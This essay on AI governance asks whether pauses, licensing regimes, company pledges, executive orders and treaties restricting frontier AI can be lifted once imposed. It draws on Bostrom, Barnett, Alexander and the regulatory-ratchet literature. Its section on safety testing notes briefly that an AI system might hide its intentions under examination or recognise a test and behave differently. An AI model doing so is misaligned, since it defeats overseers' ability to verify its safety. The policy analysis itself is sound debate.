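# Whether precautionary restrictions on frontier AI can be reversed once imposed

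## The claim that too much caution is the mistake we can recover from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the training of their successors. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed limits on this work because a very capable system that escapes human control might do grave harm. Such a limit is precautionary if it is imposed before the harm has been proved. Whether it can be lifted later matters to the decision to impose it, because a common argument for caution relies on the assumption that it can.

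The argument depends on alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and to keep pursuing them when it is more capable than the people who supervise it.

1. Alignment may be hard or easy, and nobody can tell in advance which.
2. If it is hard and developers rush, they may build a system that nobody can control, and the loss is permanent.
3. If it is easy and developers wait, humanity loses only time.
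4. A permanent loss is worse than a delay, so when in doubt, wait.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, give a version of this asymmetry argument in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book on the subject. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy and argue that the benefits of AI will still be there for a civilisation that takes the time to build it properly. They grant that smarter-than-human AI could speed up cures for cancer and the diseases of aging, so delay would ordinarily lead to more deaths, but they answer that an AI built in a rush would kill those patients anyway. That answer works if alignment is hard, but in the case that step 3 describes, where alignment is easy, the patients who die during the wait would have lived.

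Step 3 also holds only if the wait ends. If it never does, humanity loses the technology and everything it would have brought, and that loss is as permanent as the one in step 2, though it may be much smaller. Several current proposals set no end date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls for a worldwide, enforced moratorium on superintelligence "for as long as necessary". In a New York State Assembly (2026) letter, legislators want frontier laboratories to pace themselves jointly until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. These conditions are sensible for anyone who fears extinction. But such a wait lasts until someone with the authority to end it agrees that the condition has been met, and that may take far longer than solving alignment.

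### What the proposals would restrict

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt that its backers present as temporary. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarizes a debate on pausing AI that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted that year. The participants disagreed about nearly everything, but they roughly agreed on what a successful pause would look like. Governments would ban the training of models above some threshold, such as the computing power used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Smaller models would stay legal or be reviewed by a regulator.

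Licensing replaces the ban with a requirement for regulatory approval. David Manheim, one of the debaters, suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small models quickly and examine frontier models for signs of danger. Pre-release testing applies later, after training. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under chip controls, states monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that will not take part.

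The lightest proposal is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic can end this delay itself, which a company under a legal moratorium cannot do, and it loses money every week the delay lasts.

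People who favour restriction disagree about how much. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down but holds that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who eases off the accelerator when he should stop. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made a more limited request in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (reproduced on openparliament.ca). He asked for the technical, institutional and legal capability to halt frontier development if the political will arises, and said that building this off-switch would not itself shut development down.

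How easily a restriction ends depends a good deal on its type. A 14-day waiting period ends automatically, but a licensing or testing regime lets an activity go ahead only when somebody can show that a model passes, which requires a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical reading of a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed this year, concludes that most of what the regime would need to function does not yet exist, including the measurement methods, the threshold definitions and the institutions that would do the assessing. If a legislature imposed the obligations before anyone had built those parts, companies would face requirements that no one knew how to meet.

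### Repeal, resumption and recovery

"Reversing" a restriction can mean repeal, resumption or recovery, and an invented case helps to separate them. Suppose that in 2027 a country stops issuing licences for the largest AI training runs for five years. Repeal comes in 2032, when the law lapses and companies may apply again. Nobody trains a frontier model there for three more years, because the licensing office has lost its examiners and most of the engineers have moved abroad. Resumption, the restart of the restricted activity, comes in 2035, when a company begins a large run. Recovery means making up for the harm the restriction caused, as far as possible. Suppose that by 2041 the country's hospitals have the AI-designed drugs that they would otherwise have had in 2034. That recovery cannot bring back the patients who died in those seven years because they lacked the drugs.

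The claim that caution is recoverable can fail at each of these points. The rule may stay in place, as it would if the parliament extended the freeze for five years in 2032 and again in 2037. The rule may also end without the activity returning. For example, the country could replace the freeze with safety requirements so costly that no company applies. This would be a de facto ban, in which rules permit an activity on paper but make it impracticable. Or training may resume, but only after losses that cannot be reversed.

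The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for the others. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, makes repeal more likely but does not bring back engineers. Similarly, evidence that a past moratorium ended on schedule shows repeal, but not that the work started again or what was lost during the gap. If the activity never returns, whether because a government decides so or because nobody lifts the halt, the result is relinquishment, which means giving up the technology for good.

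### Bostrom's argument, and what it leaves out

The view that delay matters little compared with extinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom began by making the loss from delay look as large as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10^10 biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. If the civilisation ran human minds on computers instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

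Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed, because any realistic delay is short compared with the length of the future. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that starts late loses far less than one that dies out. If the usable future is a billion years long, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years". The delays that people could actually bring about are far shorter, at years or decades.

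The argument is a strong one for estimating what a delay would lose, but it doesn't make a halt that might be permanent any less serious. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and a halt that kept humanity from ever developing the technologies it needs to spread beyond Earth would meet that definition. Later writers have blurred the point by changing the meaning of the title. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on *astronomical waste*, authors who cite the phrase usually mean the loss from failed expansion, while Bostrom meant the loss from late expansion.

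A little algebra shows how much difference permanence makes. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe if developers go ahead now, r the lower chance if they go ahead after a wait, and q the chance that the wait never ends. Count a permanent halt as a total loss, as one would if expansion depended on advanced AI. Going ahead now then turns out well with probability 1 − p, and waiting turns out well with probability (1 − q)(1 − r). Waiting is the better choice only if

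q < (p − r) / (1 − r).

Suppose that waiting halves the risk. If the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of the wait becoming permanent is below about 11 per cent. If the risk falls from 2 per cent to 1, that chance must be below about 1 per cent. If the risk falls from 90 per cent to 45, waiting is worthwhile even with an 80 per cent chance that the wait never ends. This partly explains why people who expect disaster care so little about sunset clauses.

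Counting a permanent halt as a total loss is too harsh, since people would go on living and might still achieve a great deal with other technologies. If a future without advanced AI kept half the value of a good future with it, the 11 per cent limit would rise to 25 per cent. Others think that such a future would be bleak. Alexander guessed in 2023 that AI had about a 20 per cent chance of destroying the world, and that without AI humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered pathogens. These are one writer's guesses, but they illustrate the dispute. The loss from a permanent halt depends on how safe the world would be without AI.

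On a person-affecting view, only people who exist or will exist count, not those who merely might have existed, so galaxies left empty are not a loss. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone with this view has reason to favour speed, because people alive today benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. For someone with this view, delay therefore loses more than time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the choice numerically from this standpoint and mostly favours short delays.

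### Whether a halt would last

Many people on both sides of the pause debate think a permanent halt is unlikely. According to Alexander, most participants in 2023 assumed that any pause would have to be temporary. Chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient, until anyone can train a dangerous model on an ordinary computer, and few governments would be willing to police that. Voters who dislike AI might support a ban, but not one that covered their own laptops and gaming machines. AI is also so valuable that a country outside the halt could grow rich and powerful from it, and the countries inside would feel more pressure to resume each year as it gained on them. Manheim added that he did not expect a policy to stay in force once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant.

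Others think any halt strong enough to matter would probably become permanent. Matthew Barnett, another of the debaters, argued that a pause might last well past its planned end, and Bostrom's 2026 paper lists a brief moratorium hardening into a "de facto permaban" among the ways a pause could go wrong. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, expected the decision to lift it to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Alexander was inclined to think a pause would end, but he was not fully reassured. He observed that California has more or less stopped the building of houses, which people a century ago would have said no state could do without a hypercompetent police force.

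Both camps are reasoning from incentives and analogies, and "temporary" can mean decades. Alexander tried the most drastic limits on computing power that a forecasting tool allowed, and the forecast for transformative AI moved from 2040 to 2070. The 2040 date now looks less plausible, but a thirty-year delay is still temporary in the debaters' sense, even though most people now over sixty would die before it ended.

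The optimists' case has a further difficulty. Cheap chips and foreign rivals would end a halt by defeating it, at a moment that has nothing to do with whether anyone has solved alignment. The asymmetry argument needs a halt that holds for as long as the safety work takes and then stops holding. A regime strict enough to keep out cheap chips and foreign rivals has also shut out the main pressures that would otherwise bring it to an end, so its end depends on somebody choosing to lift it. Whether that is likely will vary from one proposal to the next, and someone who has to judge a particular proposal needs answers to these questions:

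1. What form does the restriction take, and who has the power to lift it?
2. What would hold it in place after the reason for it had weakened, and would the leading AI companies be among its defenders?
3. How did comparable restrictions end, in nuclear power, genetic engineering, arms control and AI itself, and how long did the public fear behind them last?
4. What would wear it away, and is the economic value of AI enough to do so?
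5. What would the delay cost in lives and welfare, and how much of that could anyone make good afterwards?
6. How could its drafters write it so that it ends when it should?

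## What form the restriction takes and who can lift it

Who can lift a restriction depends on its legal form. A company can drop its own pledge at a board meeting, while ending a treaty may require the agreement of every government that signed it. The forms also differ in what happens if nobody acts. American law matters most because most of the leading AI companies are American.

### From a company's pledge to a treaty

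A voluntary commitment is the easiest restriction to end. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". No outsider had to approve the change. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The company must publish each new version, and it issued at least nine in under three years. Many of the changes were minor and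 some added oversight, but the same procedure allowed Anthropic to remove its promise to pause.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is fairly easy to leave. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that left would probably have more to fear from the president's anger than from legal action.

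Pledges can become law, though. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once a legislature has written a pledge into law, the company can no longer withdraw it on its own.

A president can end an executive order by signing another one. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, observes that later administrations can easily change such orders. If nobody acts, an order carries over to the next president.

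Presidents have left about three quarters of executive orders unrevoked. Some of these no longer matter. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked at once more than 360 orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Others have effects that a successor cannot undo. Joe Biden paused construction of Donald Trump's border wall in 2021, but miles of barrier are still standing. According to *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a paper on presidential power, an order can also start a feedback loop that softens opposition to the policy. An order that closed a government computing centre and sold its chips would be simple to repeal, but repealing it would not recover the chips.

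An agency rule takes longer to remove. A US agency that wants to repeal one generally has to publish its proposal, invite comments and give reasons, just as it did when it made the rule, and the rule stays in force until the agency has finished. Opponents can then sue. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not justified the change.

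Licensing adds another default for each application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects, but the company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. A staff shortage at the agency can therefore hold up the sale but not the trial. An AI licence that worked like sales approval would turn a regulator's inaction into a ban, even if nobody intended one.

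Only the legislature can repeal a statute, though a court can strike it down. In the United States, repeal takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of both houses if the president vetoes it. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 senators can preserve a restriction that the majority wants to drop. A statute with no end date stays in force if nobody acts. A statute can also let an agency or the president lift the restriction sooner, in which case reversal depends on how that office uses the power.

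If the restriction is a treaty, one state can leave without ending it for the others. A state can usually withdraw if the treaty has an exit clause, and US presidents have withdrawn the country from treaties without a vote in Congress. Ending the treaty for everyone requires its members to agree. Any national law that a state passed to carry out the treaty stays in force after the state withdraws, so a company might also have to wait for the legislature to repeal it.

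### How likely is a halt with no end date?

In an essay for the 2023 pause debate, Matthew Barnett divided past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. His examples of short moratoria include the voluntary 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research (which combines genes from different organisms), the 2014 US moratorium on gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous), and the FDA's partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. His examples of lasting bans were the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests, which led to the 1963 test ban treaty, and many countries' moratoria on human cloning and on editing heritable genes.

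How long the halts lasted roughly matches their legal form. Scientists or agencies imposed the ones that ended quickly, while the ones that lasted relied heavily on treaties and legislation. But the legal form may not be the cause. Many people object to cloning itself, so a ban on it would have been hard to lift in any form. Six examples chosen to illustrate a distinction cannot show which explanation is right or what share of moratoria last.

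Barnett described three routes to an indefinite pause on AI. Governments could write one into law because they feared the technology, as they did with cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause, as when Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became a phase-out. Or they could impose a de facto ban, which he thought was close to what nuclear power faced in the United States.

He put the chance of such an outcome at between 10 and 50 per cent. To count, legal restrictions would have to delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a world without them, and have no fixed, predictable end date. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thinking.

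Barnett based this range on the historical cases and a trend, not on a model. Calls for strict AI regulation had been rare among people worried about AI risk before 2022 and were common a year later. He expected more of them as AI models improved, and he thought people worried about their jobs might help sustain a pause. He also doubted that developers could prove a system safe, and he expected governments to hesitate to end a long pause if they foresaw a sudden jump in capabilities.

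Calls to restrict frontier AI have grown faster than binding limits on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for a prohibition, has 71,390 signatures, and Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI. But the six companies signed an accord under which they police themselves, and Anthropic had already given up its pause commitment.

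Part of Barnett's essay also counts against a high estimate. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the price of chips by 1,000 per cent, or elevenfold, about three and a half halvings would cancel the increase in seven to ten years, or sooner with better algorithms. Controls that only raise hardware prices would therefore be unlikely to cause the ten-year delay in his definition. Barnett thought a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

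Barnett's range is not an estimate of q, the chance that a wait never ends. It includes delays that eventually end, such as a twelve-year delay imposed with no end date, and he did not find it particularly plausible that humanity would never build advanced AI. But he was estimating the chance that governments impose such restrictions at all, so anyone who accepts his range should put the chance of a long delay at least as high once some restriction is in force.

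### Bostrom's three kinds of pause

Barnett's routes all involve government. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom also considers a pause in which a developer with a technological lead uses some of that lead to take extra precautions. This pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. It needs no regulator or enforcement system, and Bostrom considers it less likely than the alternatives to end in permanent abandonment. It is also short, because he estimates the current lead, whoever holds it, at a few months.

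Anthropic made such a commitment in its February policy. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so when a pause ends depends roughly on rivals' progress, as judged by Anthropic. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in the July version.

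Competition makes this pause easy to end but also limits its use. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested no single company can slow down without regulators. A longer pause therefore needs a government, and Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose. Domestic competitors cannot end it by catching up, because the law applies to them too.

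Bostrom thinks the risk also depends on how the moratorium came about. He expects one that officials adopt for practical reasons to be easier to lift than one that follows a political mobilisation against AI, because a mobilisation could stigmatise the idea of superintelligence. An official who set a limit because a test was missing can raise it when the test arrives, but a politician who won office by calling the technology an abomination would have to explain the change to the voters who agreed. Bostrom cites no cases for this comparison. Barnett's examples fit it loosely, since biologists called the 1974 halt themselves and revulsion helped to sustain the bans on cloning. But governments might not impose a serious halt without public pressure, so advocates cannot always choose the version that is easier to lift.

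In Bostrom's comparison, a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. The ban would remove the pressure from foreign rivals, and people who wanted to lift it could not point to a country that had run advanced systems safely. Bostrom notes that competition would probably prevent endless delay in most settings, but he worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing.

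Looser enforcement would let development continue in the least cooperative states or in secret programmes, bringing back the rivals and the danger they pose. Bostrom's compromise is a short agreement. For example, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a finite period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose's contribution to the 2023 debate, argues that enforcing a moratorium would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Supporters of a pause answer that states already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without a world dictatorship, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. The comparison is fair while training needs large data centres, but it gets weaker as training gets cheaper.

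### Consensus as a way out

Pause advocates object that hardly anyone wants the permanent ban that critics attack. Manheim told Barnett that the end goal was to insist that developers build only safe systems, and that governments could allow specific forms of AI once experts concluded they were safe. He compared this to banning nuclear weapons tests while allowing the laboratory work that leads to better power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence after a very long delay. I see no reason to doubt these intentions, but the people who propose a halt may not be the ones who decide whether to lift it.

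Another reply is that a global pause would have no preset length and would end when the world agreed to end it, either because AI had become safe or because people had decided to accept the risk. The Future of Life Institute statement similarly calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, as well as strong public buy-in. The statement does not commit anyone to lifting the ban once these minimum conditions are met, and it does not name anyone to judge whether they have been.

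Requiring consensus prevents a few optimistic companies or one impatient government from lifting a ban too early on their own, but it also gives doubters a veto. Barnett expected a significant share of people to say at every stage that researchers had not done enough, because people differ in how much risk they will tolerate and in how dangerous they think AI is.

When governments disagree about a ban, the default can determine whether it continues or ends. Suppose twenty governments must decide, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of favouring an end to the ban. If lifting the ban requires unanimity, the chance of lifting it is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If the ban expires unless all twenty vote to extend it, it is almost certain to end. Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would be less extreme.

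Requiring public buy-in raises a similar difficulty. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the statement's organisers cite polling in which 64 per cent agreed with it and 5 per cent supported the status quo. That is a strong mandate for imposing a ban. Lifting the ban under the statement's own terms would require many of the same people to change their minds without having seen superintelligence work. A consensus requirement therefore guards against haste, but becomes an obstacle when the evidence is good and opinion stays divided.

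The table sets out the usual position for each form, assuming that its drafters included no end date.

| Form | Who can lift it | If nobody acts | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's voluntary commitment | The company, usually through its board | It continues until the company changes it, or lapses when a stated condition fails | Ends too early, under pressure from rivals |
| Executive order | The president or a successor, by signing a new order | It continues under the next president | Ends after an election, whatever the state of safety research |
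| Agency rule | The agency, after public comment and subject to the courts, or the legislature | The rule continues, and licence applications may wait indefinitely | Becomes a de facto ban through delay or strict requirements |
| Statute | The legislature, in the US normally with the president's signature | It continues | Outlasts its reason because a minority can block repeal |
| Treaty | One state for itself, if it can withdraw; the members together for everyone | It continues if its duration is unlimited | Becomes permanent if enforcement is tight; fails through cheating or withdrawal if it is loose |

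## What keeps a restriction in place after its reason has weakened

Most legal restrictions continue unless someone acts to end them, and several mechanisms make this less likely even after the danger has shrunk. Some affect politicians and regulators, while others come from the technology or from the length of the halt.

### The regulatory ratchet

A regulatory ratchet is the tendency of rules to tighten after scares but not loosen later. *Going by the book* (Bardach and Kagan, 2002), a study of unreasonable regulation first published in 1982, has a chapter on it.

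*The Regulatory Ratchet* (Lee, 2019) explains how a rule could persist. Its costs are spread over many people, most of whom lose little at first and never connect the loss with the rule. The people who benefit become more numerous and better organised, as do the lawyers and suppliers who serve them. When the costs become obvious, repeal has few organised supporters, so politicians add another rule to treat the symptoms.

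Lee's main example begins in the Second World War, when the US government capped wages and employers competed for workers by offering health insurance instead. Congress exempted most of this insurance from income tax, and the exemption outlived the wage caps. But workers lost their cover when they left their jobs, which gave campaigners an argument for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Lee traces a handful of such episodes in health care, enough to show that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

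The economic historian Robert Higgs described a similar pattern in the size of government. In his entry for Econlib, an online economics library, he writes that the US government reversed much, but not all, of its wartime expansion after each world war. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that emergencies change beliefs as well as institutions, because people who have lived through one become more willing to accept government control.

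Statistical tests give this account mixed support. *Crises and government* finds that currency crises are associated with larger government five years later and a bigger increase after ten. *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak 2025) applies the idea to the current run of crises. But Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, tested it on Swedish and British data going back to the early nineteenth century. If the ratchet drives growth, government's share of the economy should rise more in bad times than it falls in good ones. They found some evidence of this between the world wars, and more in Britain after 1948, but the later British effect came from rapid spending growth in good years. They concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth.

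All these tests measure spending, which is an imperfect stand-in for rules. A spending programme has to compete for money in every budget, while a ban on large training runs would cost the government very little to keep. An observer could test for a ratchet in a particular rule by comparing what the regulator adds after each incident with what it removes in years without incidents.

### Unequal blame and many vetoes

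An official who approves something harmful can expect angry victims, press coverage and perhaps a legislative inquiry, while one who blocks something useful usually faces much less criticism, because the people who would have benefited don't know who they are. Suppose a new drug would save a thousand patients and kill ten. The families of the ten will ask why the regulator approved it, so refusal can be safer for the official even when it is much worse for patients.

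A regulator can block a benefit for years. Continental Airlines spent eight years seeking permission to fly between Denver and San Diego from the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled airline routes and fares, before it sued (Navasarkian, 2022, *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector and the 1978 Airline Deregulation Act*). Unlike Continental, most of the people who would have taken those flights did not know what they were losing.

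Regulators can be blamed for delay when the people it harms know who they are. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency announced quicker procedures for life-threatening diseases that month. Patients waiting for cures that AI might discover would find it harder to organise, because nobody can tell them which cure they are missing. If legislators never summon a regulator to explain a refusal, that is one sign that it faces more blame for approvals than for refusals.

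A statute is also hard to repeal because many people can veto the change. A scare tends to move all of them in the same direction at once, which is how the restriction passes. They recover at different speeds, so the restriction can last until the slowest has changed position. In 1962 President Kennedy sent Congress a bill to increase competition in surface transport. According to Altshuler's *The politics of deregulation*, the bill never got out of committee in either house, and economists' agreement on reform had almost no political effect for the next fifteen years. When a proposal has broad support but fails in session after session, a veto may be the reason.

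Close referendums can be used to measure how long policies last. When a vote is nearly tied, small accidents decide the result, so the policies that just passed should resemble those that just failed. US states have held close referendums on more than 800 policies since 1900. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Acts of Congress and referendums abroad show similar persistence. This suggests that voters and legislators don't regularly return to old questions, because if they did, a narrow win should matter much less after several decades.

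The same data give some reason to expect AI restrictions to persist less than the average policy. Policies were less persistent if they directly affected many people or had received heavy news coverage, and both would probably be true of a ban on frontier AI. Persistence varied little with states' requirements for getting a measure onto the ballot, which suggests that formal hurdles only partly explain it.

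Some of this persistence is useful. Nielson (2023) calls agency rules that cannot change quickly "sticky regulations" and argues that they help agencies that want to encourage an activity as well as control it. A company is more likely to build an expensive testing programme if it expects the rule requiring one to remain in force after the next election. Supporters of AI restrictions therefore have a reason to want them to be hard to change, even though this would also make a mistaken restriction hard to remove.

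### A standard that nobody can meet

Some restrictions end only when someone shows that the activity is safe. Barnett sees no way to prove this for a new AI system, because the system might hide its intentions even under close examination. A breakthrough in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, could change that. Without one, he does not expect developers to prove safety within six months, and he doubts they could in decades. A temporary moratorium with this condition would therefore continue by default.

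Even when a system hides nothing, tests are a poor way to rule out a small chance of disaster. In a model of safety testing, Bostrom assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its true chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 per cent risk would then pass 80 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk would pass 90 per cent of the time. If the risk stayed the same from test to test, it would take about 25 consecutive passes to favour the 10 per cent figure by a ratio of twenty to one. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 1 per cent would take about 300. These figures hold only if the tests are independent, which they would not be if the system could recognise a test and behave accordingly.

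A regulator who refuses approval on such evidence may well be right, but would also refuse if the danger had disappeared, because no available result could show that it had. Bostrom makes the related point that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers let the results affect what they do. It is a warning sign if a regulator cannot say in advance which result would count as a pass, or raises the standard whenever a developer meets it.

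A legislature can ask for something short of proof, such as evidence that the risk is below a stated level. Such a condition can be met in principle, but people still have to agree on the level and how to measure it. Three hundred clean tests will not satisfy people who think even a 1 per cent risk of extinction is intolerable.

### How a pause can make its own end harder

A compute overhang is computing power and methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose a five-year ban stops large training runs but leaves chip and algorithm research alone. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a given budget buys four times as much computing at the end of the ban as at the start. In computer vision, better algorithms have also halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every nine months, though that estimate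 is very uncertain. At that rate, five years of progress would make each unit of computing about a hundred times as productive. The first developer to resume would then have about 400 times the effective computing power that the same money bought before the ban.

Officials who expect AI capabilities to jump when a pause ends have a reason to extend it, and extending it makes the jump larger. Barnett thinks governments might respond by extending the pause repeatedly or lifting it very slowly. Bostrom adds that people would have had no chance to adapt to weaker AI systems during the pause.

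No past moratorium closely tests this argument. Governments could reduce the problem by raising the limit in steps, so that developers use up the extra computing power gradually, but someone would have to keep enforcing the lower limits. A ban could also cover chips and algorithm research, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. This would shrink the overhang but would make the restriction much broader.

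The overhang might be smaller than the calculation suggests. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, predicts that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically in a long pause as money and talent moved elsewhere. If algorithms became twice as efficient only every three years, the multiple after five years would be about 13 instead of 400. A sign of this mechanism is that officials cite what has accumulated during a pause as their reason for extending it.

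Repeated postponement can prolong a pause even without an overhang. Bostrom attributes this to hyperbolic discounting, the habit of discounting near consequences much more steeply than distant ones. He compares it to someone who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water, then puts it off again a minute later because the water is just as cold.

The same thing could happen to officials who sincerely intend to end a pause. Suppose that ending it brings them 10 units of worry and political risk when they do it, that each further year of waiting brings 6, and that they give half weight to anything after the current year. Ending the pause today counts as 10, while ending it next year counts as half of 16, or 8, so they wait. When they compare ending it in five years with ending it in six, they give both options half weight, and five years looks better. They can therefore promise in good faith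 to lift the restriction in year five. But when that year arrives, they face the same choice as today, so they wait again.

Bostrom describes another version that does not require inconsistent preferences. If the people in charge are always neither very old nor very sick, they may always have a personal reason to wait. His simplest model assumes that successful AI would bring very long lives and that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth annually, the formula gives these results:

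| Expected years of life left without AI | Best time to wait | Risk at which to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 4 months | About 48 per cent |
| 40 | About 9 years | About 19 per cent |
| 60 | Nearly 13 years | About 13 per cent |

A government of healthy young people would wait much longer than a hospital ward would. But the wait ends in this model, because an equally young successor would also go ahead once the risk fell to 13 per cent. The wait becomes endless if each new group expects rapid safety progress that never arrives. Bostrom offers both versions only as theoretical possibilities. From outside, both would look much the same, as a series of extensions in which the promised end stays about as far away as when the pause began.

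A long halt can also disperse the people who know how to do the work. Engineers take other jobs, suppliers drop specialised products and universities train fewer students. As the industry shrinks, fewer people have a direct interest in asking the government to lift the restriction, and fewer could resume the work if it were lifted. AI Impacts argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that a cluster crushed by regulation typically does not move to another country.

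One of its examples is Bell Labs, the American telephone system's research arm, which produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system. Its research community fragmented after an antitrust case broke up the telephone system in the early 1980s. This was a corporate break-up, not a research ban, and nobody can say what the laboratory would otherwise have invented, but the example illustrates how hard it is to reassemble a successful research community. If a restriction on AI were causing a similar loss, an early sign would be fewer people with recent experience of large training runs.

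AI should be less vulnerable to this loss than industries that depend on factories and heavy equipment. Developers can store code and model weights, and researchers can work remotely. If smaller models stayed legal, many engineers could keep practising, though they would still lose experience with problems that appear only at the largest scale.

### How the American airline rules fell

Rules with powerful defenders sometimes disappear. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) controlled US airline routes and fares for about forty years, and most airlines and their unions wanted to keep those controls. In October 1978 the House voted 356 to 6, and the Senate 82 to 4, for a law that ended them. The board closed at the end of 1984.

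Economists had made the case for reform long before. Lucile Keyes criticised the limits on new airlines in 1949, and Richard Caves called for relatively free competition in 1962. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research institute, the breakthrough came in 1965, when Michael Levine compared fares. Flights within California, which the CAB did not regulate, cost about half as much as interstate flights of similar length. This gave reformers a working example, in the same country, of air travel without CAB regulation.

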